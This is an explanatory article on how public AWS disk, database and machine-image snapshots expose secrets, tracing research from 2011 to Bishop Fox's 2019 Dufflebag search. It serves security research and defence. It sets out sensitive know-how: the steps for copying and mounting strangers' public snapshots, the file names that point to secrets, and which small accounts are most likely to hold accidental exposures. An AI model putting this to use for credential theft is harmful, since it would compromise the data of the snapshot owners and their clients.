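# Publicly exposed cloud snapshots found by security researchers

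## How a private disk becomes a public snapshot

A public snapshot is a saved copy of a disk or database that any customer of the cloud provider can open. Some owners publish snapshots on purpose, sometimes overlooking part of the data in them, and others publish them by accident. Since 2011, security researchers have listed and opened public snapshots, mostly on Amazon's cloud, and found passwords, source code and personal data in them.

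Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out servers and storage. A company might run an online shop on one rented server. The server's disk is a volume, a virtual hard disk that the company can detach and attach to a different server. AWS provides volumes through a service called Elastic Block Store (EBS). The company keeps the server and the volume in an account, the unit in which a cloud customer owns resources and sets permissions. A large company may have hundreds of accounts. Each resource is also in a region, a geographic division of the cloud.

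Amazon does not back up the shop's volume automatically. Backups are the customer's responsibility, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshots*, so the shop's administrator schedules one every night. Each backup is a snapshot, which is a copy of the volume at one moment. Anyone with permission can create a new, identical volume from it.

Machine images and database snapshots, both related to disk snapshots, also matter here. A machine image is a template for starting new servers (Amazon's are called AMIs, for Amazon Machine Images). Alestic's *Creating Public AMIs Securely for EC2* (2011), a post on a blog about Amazon's cloud, describes the common type as a snapshot registered as a template. If the shop gets busy before Christmas, the administrator can register last night's snapshot and start five more servers from it. A database snapshot is the equivalent of a disk snapshot for Amazon's Relational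 Database Service (RDS), in which Amazon runs the database software for the customer. If the shop keeps its orders there, a database snapshot restores the orders but not the shop's server.

### What the nightly copy contains

Amazon makes a snapshot by copying a disk's blocks, the small fragments into which the disk divides its data, regardless of which files they belong to. The person taking the snapshot therefore can't choose which files to include the way they could when sending a colleague a folder.

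The first snapshot of a volume copies every block that the server has written. Later ones store only the blocks that are new or have changed. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* gives the example of a volume with room for 200 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) that holds 50 GiB of data, so the first snapshot is 50 GiB. Before the next backup, the server changes 20 GiB and adds 10 GiB, so the second snapshot takes up 30 GiB. The second snapshot also refers to the unchanged blocks in the first, so anyone it is shared with can build a volume containing all 60 GiB that were on the disk at the time of that backup.

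On a working server, "everything" includes much that people don't usually think of as data. The shop's software needs a database password, which is probably stored in a configuration file. It may also need an access key, a credential that lets a program act in the company's cloud account. The disk will also hold keys for logging in to other machines and a history of the commands administrators have typed, sometimes with passwords in them. Keeping all this on the disk is not careless in itself, since the server needs most of it to work, and the risk is ordinary as long as the disk stays private.

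Less obviously, a public snapshot can also expose deleted files. Deleting a file normally removes only the file system's reference to it. The contents stay in their disk blocks until something overwrites them, and a snapshot copies those blocks too. Alestic's *Hidden Dangers in Creating Public EBS Snapshots on EC2* (2009) tested this by publishing a snapshot of a volume from which a file containing a $100 Amazon gift certificate had been deleted. Alestic reported two years later that a reader had recovered the file and redeemed the certificate almost immediately. The test shows that deleted files can be recovered, but not how often they survive, which depends on how much the server writes after the deletion.

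Cleaning up before taking the snapshot is harder than it looks. An administrator who deletes the command history and then logs out may leave a new one behind, because the shell writes the session's commands to disk on exit. AWS's *Recommendations for creating shared Linux AMIs* covers this problem and adds that even secure deletion tools may miss hidden copies made by the file system. Alestic preferred to build the public disk separately, so that the publisher knows every file on it. Copying the visible files from a running server to a fresh volume and taking the snapshot from that also excludes deleted blocks, but the author called this too risky for his own use because any secret in a visible file would be copied too.

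If the company moves its shop elsewhere, shuts down the old server and deletes the volume, the snapshots still remain until someone deletes them too, and any that were public stay public.

The UK Ministry of Justice tells teams on its cloud platform that automated database snapshots are deleted with the source database, while manual ones remain. Only manual snapshots can be public, so every public database snapshot is of the type that remains after its database is deleted. AWS's *How do I share manual Amazon RDS DB snapshots* instructs customers to copy an automated snapshot before sharing it.

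### Private, shared and public

A new snapshot is private, so only the owner's account can use it. According to AWS's *New – Block Public Sharing of Amazon EBS Snapshots*, AWS has offered disk snapshots since 2008 and sharing since 2009, and the vast majority of snapshots stay private. Owners still have the three options described in AWS's launch post for sharing, *Shared Snapshots for EC2’s Elastic Block Store Volumes*: they can keep a snapshot private, share it with a list of other customers, or share it with everyone. AWS extended these options to database snapshots on 28 October 2015, with a limit of 20 named accounts (*Amazon RDS now supports sharing database snapshots across accounts*, 2015).

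The middle state exists so that companies can share snapshots between their own accounts. Many companies use separate accounts for development, testing and live operation, so that a developer's mistake cannot bring down the live system. In an example from Barr's *Amazon RDS Update*, a company finds a bug in production and shares a snapshot of the live database with the developers who have to diagnose it, so they never need access to the production account. Amazon's permission system treats this as one account sharing with another, even if both belong to the same company.

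Anyone with an AWS account can access a public snapshot, and anyone can open an account. Owners can make only unencrypted snapshots public.

The permission also covers the whole snapshot. In its documentation on sharing, AWS warns owners that they are giving others access to "all of the data on the snapshot", and no setting withholds individual directories or files. Without changing the original, a recipient can create a volume from the snapshot or copy the snapshot into their own account, which AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lifecycle* describes as an ordinary use of the feature.

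If an owner makes a snapshot public by mistake, making it private again prevents new copies but does not affect any that strangers have already made. This is because whoever copies a public snapshot owns the copy, as AWS's *Sharing public snapshots for Amazon RDS* explains for databases.

A snapshot stays in the region where its owner created it. To offer it in another region, the owner has to copy it there and share the copy. If the shop's administrator does this and later wants to undo it, he has to find two snapshots in two regions.

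### Why owners choose "public"

There are good reasons to publish a snapshot. AWS itself distributed public datasets this way before it let customers do the same. The launch post describes creating a 180 GB volume from one of these datasets, attaching it to a server and starting to look through it, all in about 15 seconds. It suggests that teachers could share reference data with a class and researchers could share results. Software vendors publish trial versions and test data. Machine images are often made to be published. Operating system makers publish them, along with disks, so that customers can start servers from them, and *Beyond S3*, a 2018 survey of public resources by the security company Duo, names the Linux distribution Ubuntu as a very large publisher.

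The bad reasons are more varied, and one is convenience. To share a snapshot with named accounts, the owner has to look up and enter each account's 12-digit number, whereas choosing "public" once gives everyone access. Duo found that some customers had made a backup public so they could reach it from somewhere else. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that a public database snapshot lets a customer share data without dealing with roles and policies, the rules that govern who may do what in an account. The shop's administrator, for example, wants a contractor to look at last night's backup, doesn't have the contractor's account number to hand, and picks "public", intending to change it back later that day.

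TechTarget's *Public snapshots pose significant Amazon EBS security risks* describes a similar real case. A client of a Croatian cloud consultancy was sharing snapshots of its build servers (machines that turn source code into finished software) so people could use them remotely. The consultants thought this was risky, looked for others, and soon found more than 30 public snapshots of the same kind of server.

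Other owners seem to have made their snapshots public by accident. TechTarget's article notes how easily a user can pick the public option unintentionally. Ben Morris of the security firm Bishop Fox, who searched Amazon's public disk snapshots in 2019, told TechCrunch (2019) that administrators all too often choose the wrong settings. Incorrect instructions can also lead to exposure. After the researcher Rami McCarthy published *Publicly Exposed AWS Document DB Snapshots* (ramimac.me, 2024), about another type of database, a reader traced some of the exposed snapshots to a documentation error and worked with AWS to correct it.

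Some owners publish an image deliberately without knowing everything it contains. In its *Reminder about Safely Sharing and Using Public AMIs* (June 2011), AWS told customers that some of them had unknowingly left credentials in machine images they had shared with everyone. A reminder to check which snapshots are public would not have helped these customers, because they had meant to share the images but not the credentials inside them.

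Most of these explanations come from people who found exposed snapshots or wrote about them, and few come from the owners. They are good evidence that each kind of mistake happens, but almost none about which is most common. The permission doesn't show whether an owner meant to make a snapshot public, because it looks the same for a software vendor sharing one deliberately and an administrator who forgot to change it back. Duo gave up on determining intent and reported only how many resources were public. Amazon left that judgement to the owners. When TechCrunch asked about Morris's findings, a spokesperson said Amazon had advised owners to take a snapshot offline "if the setting was unintentional".

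### Why strangers can find them

By the time Duo published its survey, stories about exposed storage buckets were appearing almost weekly. A bucket is a container for files in S3, Amazon's general storage service, and like a snapshot it is private until its owner changes the settings. Amazon lists public snapshots but not public buckets, so an outsider has to guess a bucket's name. A long random name therefore gives a bucket some protection, though weak, that an obvious name like "backups" does not. Frichette notes in *Loot Public EBS Snapshots* that many exposed AWS resources have this protection, because an outsider must first learn the resource's identifier.

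Any AWS customer can list all the public disk snapshots in a region. They can do the same for public database snapshots, which are listed with their owners' account numbers. AWS's *Make your AMI publicly available for use in Amazon EC2* explains that public machine images appear in a catalogue. An outsider who knows a company's account number can narrow the list of disk snapshots to that company's.

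The lists make sense because a university that publishes a dataset wants people to find it. When AWS launched sharing, it included a way to look up shared snapshots and its own public datasets. The shop's backup goes into the same list, even if it is public for only an hour. That makes it easier to find than something like a bucket with an obscure name, so an administrator can't count on nobody coming across it in that time. Morris said his system would copy a disk that was exposed for even a couple of minutes.

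To see a snapshot's contents, which the list does not show, an outsider has to create a volume from it in the same region, attach the volume to their own server and read it. AWS has an interface for working with a snapshot's blocks directly, but it does not support public snapshots, according to AWS's *Concepts for EBS direct APIs*. Opening a snapshot therefore takes some time and money, while listing it takes almost none, so a researcher can easily count far more snapshots than they open.

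Once he has built the volume, the original server's defences no longer matter, because the shop's firewall doesn't protect a copy on someone else's server. Bishop Fox's *Uncovering Secrets in Exposed EBS Volumes with Dufflebag open-source tool* notes that some of the secrets Morris found came from internal machines that were not reachable from the internet.

According to McCarthy, this sort of research requires only that a resource can be made public and that there is some way to list the public ones. Disk snapshots, database snapshots and machine images meet both requirements, and Duo identified them in 2018 as the three types for which AWS supplied a complete list. Owners can also make archives public in Glacier, Amazon's long-term storage service, but in practice outsiders can't list them because they would have to guess both the account number and the archive's name. The list doesn't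 have to come from Amazon, though. Duo scanned the internet and identified publicly reachable search databases that AWS ran for its customers, even though their addresses contained long random strings.

The second requirement also limits what this research can find. If the shop's administrator mistypes the contractor's account number and shares the backup with a stranger's account, the data has still left the company, but the snapshot is visible only to that account and never appears in the public list.

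## Public machine images and the first counts, 2011 to 2018

The first large searches covered machine images rather than backups. People usually publish images on purpose, so these searches mainly showed what publishers overlook on the disks they share. Two academic groups separately searched the same Amazon catalogue in late 2010 and early 2011.

### Keys left in public images

In *AmazonIA* (2011), Bugiel, Nürnberger and colleagues examined 1,225 Linux images from Amazon's European and US East regions, about 12% of the free Linux images then public. Of these, 1,100 were built on disk snapshots. To read one, the researchers' program started a server from the image, detached its disk and attached the disk to a server of their own. This also worked on images whose publishers had disabled logins to protect the software inside. The other 125 images were of an older type that Amazon stored in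 S3, and the program could read those over a remote login.

The program then looked for file names that usually indicate secrets, such as "id_rsa", the default name for a private login key, or any name containing "secret". It also looked for command histories and source code, and when it found them, the researchers inspected the image by hand. The search could easily miss a password in a file with an ordinary name, so the results are minimums.

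The researchers found 20 access keys, 16 unencrypted private keys for logging in to other machines, and the private keys of three valid website certificates. They also found credentials for seven private source code repositories, most of which belonged to businesses. One image contained a photo of its publisher holding a badge with his name and employer on it.

Bugiel and colleagues considered the access keys their most significant find. They estimated that an attacker with one key could cost the owner more than $3,000 a day in server charges. The attacker might also reach the owner's stored data. Until September 2010 Amazon's customers had to use a single key for all their services, and many seemed not to have switched to the more limited keys Amazon then introduced.

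Some of these keys were there because of how Amazon's tools worked. To make an image of the older type, the publisher had to use an access key on the server they were copying, and the key could end up in the copy. Publishers of the newer, snapshot-based type had used keys on the server to reach other Amazon services. They "just forgot to remove their API keys", Thomas Schneider, one of the researchers, told eWeek. Snapshot-based images accounted for 14 of the 20 keys. The other six were in the 125 older images, a rate almost four times as high, although six is a small number.

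Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues (2012), in *A Security Analysis of Amazon’s Elastic Compute Cloud Service*, tried to examine every public image in four regions between November 2010 and May 2011. They analysed 5,303 of the 9,650 images listed in the catalogue. Some of the others would not start, and some started but did not accept a connection. Windows images caused the most trouble, because Amazon could not supply a working username and password for 45% of them.

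Their program started a server from each image, logged in by trying common usernames, and ran a set of tests on it. This took 21 minutes on average for a Linux image. The tests found 67 access keys and 56 private login keys. Of the login keys, 54 had no passphrase, so anyone who copied them could use them.

Balduzzi and colleagues also looked in places where people don't deliberately store secrets. They found command histories in 612 images. These histories totaled 158,354 lines and contained 74 credentials that someone had typed as part of a command. Twenty of the credentials were for services outside the image, including four for databases in Amazon's RDS. Another 187 images held records of failed logins, which can reveal passwords because the system records a password typed too early as the username.

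The two groups found access keys at similar rates, about 1.6 per hundred images for Bugiel and colleagues and 1.3 for Balduzzi and colleagues. These results only partly confirm each other, because both groups searched the same catalogue within months of each other and must have opened many of the same images. Adding the 20 keys to the 67 would therefore count some of them twice.

Both groups found another kind of leftover far more often. An administrator typically logs in to a Linux server with a private key and stores the matching public key on the server. If the public key stays in a published image, the publisher can log in to servers that other customers start from it. Bugiel and colleagues found such keys in about 30% of the 1,100 snapshot-based images, while Balduzzi and colleagues found leftover login keys or passwords in 21.8% of theirs. A leftover public key endangers the customer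 who uses the image and reveals little about its publisher. eWeek missed this distinction when it reported that a majority of the images contained keys for authenticating with other services and servers, far more than the published figures support.

### Recovering deleted files

The gift certificate experiment of 2009 had shown that a stranger could recover a deleted file from a public snapshot. To measure how widespread the problem was in images, Balduzzi and colleagues ran a standard recovery tool on 1,100 randomly chosen Linux images. The tool recovered files from 98% of them, with between six and more than 40,000 files per image and 28.3 GB in total.

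The 98% figure may overstate the exposure. A Linux server creates and deletes temporary files as it starts, and the researchers ran their tests on servers they had started, so a handful of recovered files may be only temporary ones. The types of file are more informative. The recovered files included 293 Amazon certificates and access keys, 232 private login keys, 151 private encryption keys and 336 Microsoft Office documents. To protect the owners' privacy, the researchers identified file types automatically and did not read the contents, so they couldn't say how many of the keys still worked.

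Per image, that is about 20 times as many deleted Amazon keys and certificates as the 67 access keys the same researchers found in ordinary files. A few images may account for many of the deleted ones. Still, the difference suggests that forgetting to delete a key was the smaller part of the problem. Many publishers had apparently deleted their keys, and would have seen nothing wrong if they had then looked through the disk's folders.

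Amazon's own staff were not immune. The researchers recovered 8,996 deleted files from an official image that Amazon had published.

Whether an image still contains deleted files depends on how the publisher made it. Amazon offered four methods. One copied the disk file by file, which omits deleted data. The other three, including the one that starts from a snapshot, copied blocks, which can include deleted data. Ordinary backup snapshots therefore have the same weakness, though the rates measured in images may not apply to them.

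Balduzzi and colleagues told Amazon about the leftover credentials on 19 May 2011 and about the deleted files on 24 June. Amazon contacted the customers whose credentials were exposed. If it couldn't reach a customer immediately, it made that customer's image private. It also checked the images the researchers had recovered files from, and then started checking the rest of the catalogue.

Academic interest had so far centred on images, which later work such as Security Café's *AWS CloudQuarry* (2024) examined again on a larger scale. But Bugiel and colleagues had also taken a first look at public disk snapshots not registered as images. They reported one find, a private picture of the owner, and warned that snapshots carried the same risk as images of publishing data unintentionally.

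### NTEH's search of disk snapshots

NTEH (NVTEH in some reports), a Croatian consultancy, came across its client's shared build servers. According to TechTarget, NTEH first found about 30 snapshots, all of servers running the build program Jenkins, then automated the search and extended it to other kinds of disk.

NTEH's program watched for newly public snapshots, sent a notification when one appeared, and tried to pick out those likely to contain sensitive data. The Next Web's *Amazon Web Services users are carelessly leaking tons of sensitive data* (2017) reports that NTEH then vetted these snapshots and found patient files with genome sequences in snapshots owned by leading US universities, access keys belonging to very large companies, employee contracts, and source code for proprietary software.

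NTEH also traced snapshots to their owners and spoke to them, which the academic groups had not reported doing for their finds. Most owners doubted that their data was exposed until the consultants showed them evidence. One company said it would have to call a board meeting, and another said the leak might ruin it. These reactions are good evidence that at least some owners had not meant to publish the data.

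They do not show how common such cases were. NTEH's chief executive, Ivo Ugrina, said that dozens of snapshots containing data that should not be public appeared every day, but the published accounts don't give the number of snapshots NTEH opened or of owners who confirmed a mistake. NTEH also sold cloud advice, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

The security company RedLock reported a related problem in April 2017. In Duo's summary, RedLock found several thousand databases with sensitive data, including customer records and encrypted passwords, that were public because of how their owners had configured database and disk snapshots. One explanation was that some users took "public" to mean everyone in their own organisation.

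### Duo's census of May 2018

Scott Piper, a security consultant working for Duo, then used Amazon's own lists to count what was public. He did not open anything, so he could not report what was inside, but his census covers the whole public list, while earlier searches had covered only part of it.

| | Disk snapshots | Database snapshots | Machine images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public copies | 116,386 | 373 | 711,598 |
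| Accounts that own them | 3,213 | 227 | 20,952 |
| Accounts with fewer than ten | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| Accounts with exactly one | 79% | 89% | 51% |
| Share of all copies held by accounts with exactly one (calculated) | 2% | 54% | 1.5% |

Duo did not judge intent, but it noted that people more often share machine images on purpose, so the largest number in the table is the least alarming. The 373 database snapshots are far fewer than RedLock's several thousand databases, but the two figures can be compatible because one snapshot can contain several databases and RedLock's finding also involved disk snapshots.

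Duo contacted Amazon on 30 January 2018 and gave it all the data. After a phone call on 8 February, Duo agreed to delay its article while Amazon contacted customers and looked into possible changes. Duo sent a draft on 14 March, received Amazon's feedback on 8 May, and published a week later. During those three and a half months, Amazon contacted customers with public database snapshots, so some of the 373 may have been private again by the time Duo published the figure.

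### Why single snapshots matter more than the total

Ubuntu's account owned 53,636 of the 116,386 disk snapshots, or 46%, so the total is a poor measure of how many people made a mistake. Other accounts owned the remaining 62,750.

Most of the remainder also belongs to a few accounts. If 79% of the 3,213 accounts had one snapshot each, together they held about 2,500. Another 18% had between two and nine. Even if all of those had nine, the accounts with fewer than ten would hold only about 8,000 snapshots, or 7% of the total. At least 93% must therefore belong to about a hundred accounts, including Ubuntu's. The total can rise or fall by thousands when one large publisher changes how many snapshots it shares, even if the number of people who have exposed a backup by mistake stays the same.

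These figures also allow a rough check on Ugrina's claim. Two dozen sensitive snapshots a day would be almost 9,000 a year, more than all the small accounts combined held at the time of the census. His estimate was too high unless owners withdrew most of these snapshots quickly or many came from accounts with large numbers of snapshots.

Accounts with a single public snapshot are the natural place to start looking for accidental exposures. A software publisher tends to accumulate snapshots because it releases new versions and copies each one to several regions, while an administrator who makes one backup public for a contractor and forgets about it leaves only one. Bugiel and colleagues made a similar argument about machine images in 2011. They suggested that an attacker who wanted access keys with little effort should start with publishers who had released only a few images, or had given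 them names like "backup" or "test", because those publishers were more likely to be inexperienced. They did not report whether such images contained more keys.

Starting with the accounts that have only one public snapshot also saves time. Bugiel and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image. At that speed, one server would need more than two years to check all 116,386 disk snapshots, but less than three weeks to check the roughly 2,500 from single-snapshot accounts. Those snapshots would cover 79% of the accounts, while the same time spent on Ubuntu's snapshots would mostly turn up copies of the same operating system.

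A single public snapshot only suggests a mistake, since a university may have published one dataset on purpose. The rule can also miss serious cases. If a company's backup script makes every nightly snapshot public, the account will soon have hundreds and look like a software publisher's.

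## Bishop Fox's search of public disk snapshots, 2019

In 2019, Ben Morris of Bishop Fox opened public disk snapshots in one Amazon region and found about 50 confirmed exposures. A confirmed exposure is a public snapshot that a researcher has opened and judged to hold data its owner would not have meant to publish. Duo had earlier counted every public disk snapshot without opening any, and NTEH had opened some but published no count.

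He presented the work on 9 August 2019 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Bishop Fox (2019) called the talk "More Keys Than A Piano" in its press release, but the TIB AV-Portal library catalogue lists it as *More Keys than the Janitor*.

Most of these disks were not the ones behind public machine images. Making an image public does not automatically make the snapshot behind it public, so that snapshot may not appear on the list Morris used. The researchers at Security Café, who later searched public images, estimated that their work overlapped with his by less than 5%.

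### How the search worked

Morris wrote a program, Dufflebag, to open the snapshots and search them. Bishop Fox's *Dufflebag*, a blog post about the program, describes most of the steps needed to read a single snapshot:

1. Get the list of public snapshots in the region from Amazon.
2. Copy one of them.
3. Create a volume from the copy.
4. Attach the volume to a running server.
5. Mount it, so that the server shows the disk's contents as ordinary folders and files.
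6. Search for files that are likely to contain secrets, and save them.
7. Delete the volume and the copy.

An administrator who knows Amazon's cloud could do this by hand for one disk, but doing it for thousands was hard. Amazon's disk service has no search function, so the only way to find out whether a snapshot contains a password is to build a disk from it and look.

Morris estimated that the public data totaled petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). This fits Duo's count of 116,386 snapshots, since two petabytes would average about 17 gigabytes per snapshot, an ordinary size for a server's disk. At 100 megabytes a second, one machine would need more than seven months to read two petabytes.

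Dufflebag avoided this by using many servers and reading selectively. It ran on Elastic Beanstalk, an Amazon service that adds and removes servers as an application's workload rises and falls. It chose which files to save by their names. Kali Linux Tutorials' *Dufflebag* reproduces the program's instructions, which include names to skip and names to look for. The names to look for include those of command histories and "/etc/shadow", the file where Linux keeps scrambled versions of its users' passwords.

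A matching file name is only a lead, because practically every Linux disk has an /etc/shadow file, including those that Ubuntu publishes for anyone to use. Bishop Fox's post showed a sample from what it described as "many thousands" of these files. That is good evidence that the program could read disks in bulk, but not that thousands of owners had made a mistake. Someone still had to judge whether the saved files came from private servers, which is why the number of confirmed exposures is so much smaller.

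Like the earlier image searches, Bishop Fox's search could miss a secret in a file with an unremarkable name. Searches of this kind also miss deleted files, because mounting a disk shows only the files that the file system still lists.

Searching the whole cloud was also difficult in practice, because the setup has to be repeated in every region and Bishop Fox found that any step could fail for no clear reason. If the clean-up fails, the searcher keeps paying for unused disks. On the tool's page, Bishop Fox tells users to watch their accounts in case an error runs up a bill.

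Techzine's *Hundreds of AWS backups leak sensitive data* reports that Morris built his collection within two months and spent a few hundred dollars on Amazon's cloud. If that means $300 to $500, each confirmed exposure cost $6 to $10, not counting his time, so Amazon's charges would not have deterred a thief. Morris deleted each snapshot's data after checking it.

Some of these steps may no longer be necessary. According to Unit 42's *Open Source Tool Release*, Amazon introduced an interface for reading a snapshot's blocks directly, in December 2019, after Morris's search. The interface doesn't support public snapshots, but it presumably works on a copy that a stranger makes of one.

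### From 50 exposures to an estimate for every region

According to *Post Hacker Summer Camp*, from the newsletter tl;dr sec, Morris confirmed 50 exposures by hand in one region and estimated roughly 750 to 1,250 across all regions. That range is 15 to 25 times 50, and Amazon had roughly 15 to 25 regions. (By 2024, Rami McCarthy could list snapshots in 28.) Morris therefore seems to have assumed that every region had about as many exposures as the one he searched.

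Regions differ a great deal in size, though, so the number of regions matters less than the share of all exposures that were in the one he searched. Dividing 50 by that share gives the total:

| Share of all exposures in the searched region | Implied total |
|---:|---:|
| 4% | 1,250 |
| 6.7% | 750 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 20% | 250 |
| 50% | 100 |

Morris's range corresponds to the first two rows. A researcher who can search only one region has good reason to pick a busy one, where there is more to find. If Morris did, the true total could be lower than his estimate by several hundred or more.

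There is some evidence that public snapshots cluster in a few regions. McCarthy reported on ramimac.me that when he listed the public snapshots of Amazon's DocumentDB databases in 2024, all 52 were in six of the 28 regions. If each snapshot had been equally likely to be in any region, about 24 regions would have had at least one. This doesn't give a corrected figure for disks, because these were database snapshots and some regions may not have offered DocumentDB, but it is a reason not to assume that disk snapshots are spread evenly.

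Other errors make the estimate too low. Dufflebag could miss secrets, so 50 is a minimum for the region, and a more thorough search might have found many more. These errors could partly offset the effect of choosing a busy region, but nobody knows by how much.

He found the 50 exposed disks over two months. If some were public for only a few minutes, fewer than 50 were exposed at any one moment.

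The estimate is therefore rough, but it suggests that probably hundreds of disks were exposed, and possibly more than a thousand. Techzine misreported the upper figure as the total number of public snapshots in all of Amazon's regions, though Duo had counted almost a hundred times as many public snapshots a year earlier.

### The larger numbers in the publicity

In the abstract for his talk, Morris wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of others were apparently unaware of the public setting and were exposing secrets. Bishop Fox repeated the phrase in its blog post. The figure cannot be a count of confirmed exposures, because it is at least 160 times the upper end of Morris's own estimate.

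The phrase can't be a count of owners either, because Duo had found only 3,213 accounts with public disk snapshots. It might describe the length of Amazon's public list, if the list had grown since Duo's census, but other sources give lower figures. Carnal0wnage's *WeirdAAL update* (2020), a post by a security researcher who had watched the talk, put the list at tens of thousands of snapshots, as did Frichette.

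The press release makes the more modest claim that the public setting had exposed the secrets of "thousands of people and companies" who had misconfigured their accounts. That is still hard to reconcile with the other figures. If Duo's count of accounts was still about right in 2019, even 2,000 such owners would have been 62% of everyone with a public disk snapshot.

Morris's estimate fits Duo's census better. If there were 750 to 1,250 exposures among the 116,386 snapshots, roughly one public snapshot in 90 to 155 would have held something private. The share of accounts affected could have been much higher, between 23% and 39% of those with public disk snapshots, if each exposure belonged to a different account. That is high but not absurd, given how many of those accounts had only one public snapshot.

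This also affects how easily a thief could find the exposed disks. If most of them were among the 8,000 or fewer snapshots in small accounts, a thief who searched only those could expect to find an exposed disk in about every six to eleven snapshots, or more often if there were fewer than 8,000. A thief who opened snapshots at random would need to open about a hundred to find one.

### What was on the disks

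The exposed disks came from large healthcare providers, technology companies, government contractors and others, according to tl;dr sec. A contractor's disk can also contain data from clients, who do not control the disk's snapshot settings.

Some of what Morris found, such as personal data and application source code, was damaging in itself. He also found credentials that could give access to other systems. These included application keys, which a program uses to identify itself to another service, SSH private keys for logging in to servers, administrators' credentials, and what the press release describes as a set of root credentials. "Root" can mean the most powerful user on one server or the owner of a whole Amazon account, and the release does not specify which. Root credentials for an account would be far more serious, because a thief could use them to control every server, volume and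 snapshot in it.

*Finding Secrets In Publicly Exposed EBS Volumes* (Morris, 2019) also listed TLS certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to visitors. A certificate alone isn't secret, since the website sends it to every visitor. But the server also needs the matching private key, and someone with both could impersonate the site.

Morris also found VPN configurations, which he said he could have used to set up a tunnel into a company's network. A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that lets an employee at home use a company's internal systems as if they were in the office. According to Techzine, he did not use the login details. He was right not to, since that would have been breaking in, but it means the study can't show how many of them still worked. An old backup may contain a password that its owner changed years ago.

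The secrets from internal servers matter because companies often rely heavily on isolation from the internet to protect those servers. For example, an online shop's build server might hold all of the shop's source code and the passwords for installing new versions. The shop may worry little about leaving these on the disk, because anyone who wants to read them would first have to get into its network. If an administrator makes one backup of that server public, an outsider can read the disk without entering the network, and may find the credentials for getting in.

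The usual scan of the shop's internet addresses won't reveal the problem, because the build server isn't reachable from the internet. The server's logs won't show an intruder either, because the outsider never contacts the server. To find the exposure, a security team has to check the permissions on the snapshots.

### Whether Amazon's service had a flaw

Public sharing was a documented feature of Amazon's disk service, and snapshots were private by default. Bishop Fox began its press release by saying it had "discovered a flaw" in the service, and Morris also called it a vulnerability. In the same release, the company attributed the exposures to customers who had "mistakenly misconfigured" their accounts, which is a different explanation from a flaw in the service.

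Morris's tool found the snapshots through Amazon's list, which is open to every customer. Some coverage made the method sound more like an intrusion than it was. Techzine, for example, wrote that the tool used Amazon's "internal search function".

A software company can often fix a flaw for everyone by issuing an update, but Amazon could not have switched off public sharing without affecting everyone who used it deliberately. Each owner therefore had to correct their own mistake. In 2024, McCarthy asked Amazon for help with an exposed database, and Amazon replied that the customer had to resolve the problem.

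There is still a reasonable case against Amazon's design, because a single setting could expose an entire disk and Amazon then added that disk to a list that strangers could search. McCarthy agreed that the responsibility lay with the customer, but called the feature a "footgun", programmers' slang for something that makes it easy to harm yourself by accident. "Unsafe design" would have been a fairer description than "flaw", because it would have put some of the responsibility on Amazon without suggesting that its access controls had failed.

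Datadog Security Labs' *Publicly shared EBS snapshot* treats a public snapshot as generally a sign of an unintended misconfiguration. This is a sensible assumption for a company that has no reason to publish disks, but it can't be true of most snapshots on the list if the large publishers share theirs on purpose. Datadog also notes that an attacker who has broken into an account may make a snapshot public to copy it to another account. An owner who finds an unexpected public snapshot should therefore consider whether an intruder made it public.

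In response to Morris's findings, Amazon said it had notified customers with public snapshots and advised them to take any unintentional ones offline. Such a notice could reach customers in regions Morris had not searched, but it left them to act. In 2011 Amazon had made some machine images private itself, but its reported reply in 2019 does not mention doing the same for disk snapshots.

Morris recommended encryption as an "easy fix", because owners cannot make an encrypted snapshot public. In the press release, he told customers to always tick the encryption box. Amazon pointed out that customers could make encryption the default, which is more reliable because administrators don't have to remember it.

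Encryption comes too late to protect a snapshot that is already public. Bishop Fox advised owners to make the snapshot private, work out what was on it, replace every exposed password and key, and find out how the snapshot became public. Owners have no good way to tell whether somebody has a copy, so the firm also advised them to treat everything on the disk as public. Morris said that he had copied disks for many weeks without anyone noticing.

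### The release of Dufflebag

Bishop Fox did not release Dufflebag at the conference. It said it had waited to give the affected parties time to deal with the problem and to make the program easier to use. tl;dr sec, which reported on the talk that month, expected the source code in a few weeks. Ecosyste.ms' *Search exposed EBS volumes for secrets*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, dates the project's online repository to 20 August 2019, but the repository may have been private at first. The tool was public by 5 February 2020, when Vulners' *Dufflebag* (2020) listed it, so the delay was at most about six months.

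The firm presented the tool mainly as a way for companies to find their own data. A company does not need the tool for accounts it knows about, because it can filter Amazon's list of public snapshots by account number. After watching the talk, Carnal0wnage wrote a short program that does this. The program needs only read-only access to Amazon's server service and does not open any disks. Carnal0wnage suggested using it to monitor one's own organisation and for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security problems.

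Dufflebag is more useful for accounts the company doesn't know about. An employee may have opened one with a company credit card for a project that finished years ago. Security teams call such systems "shadow IT". The company can't look up an account number it doesn't have, but it can search the contents of public disks for its own name. The same search could find its data on a supplier's disk. This is the strongest reason for publishing the tool, since a company would otherwise have to build something similar itself.

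Dufflebag is at least as useful to thieves as to companies looking for their own exposed data. The list of public snapshots was already available to everyone, and opening one was not difficult. Exposed disks had been protected by the tedium of opening thousands of others to find them, most of which Dufflebag removes. As released, it searched everyone's disks. Bishop Fox wrote that users could change it from searching for "the worlds' secrets to just yours" with a few small tweaks. Even then, a company has to open strangers' disks to find out whether its name is on them.

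Supporters of publication can answer that a capable thief did not need to wait, because Morris had explained the method in August and his own search had cost only a few hundred dollars. The issue of tl;dr sec that summarised the talk also summarised an essay by the security researcher Halvar Flake, who argued that attackers are likely to learn of unreleased weaknesses anyway and that detailed publication helps defenders keep up. Flake was writing about software vulnerabilities, which an update can often fix. Each owner of a public snapshot has to notice and correct the problem separately, so defenders may take much longer to catch up.

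The delay therefore probably helped owners who read Amazon's notice and acted on it, but did little for those who had forgotten the account existed. A tool that searched only for a name supplied by the user seems easier to justify than the version Bishop Fox released. A thief could have removed that restriction, but would have needed to know how.

Bishop Fox still offered Dufflebag on its website in 2026. The last code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms was in April 2023, and by April 2025, 297 GitHub users had starred the project to show their interest.

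## Public database snapshots: Mitiga in 2022 and Rami McCarthy in 2024

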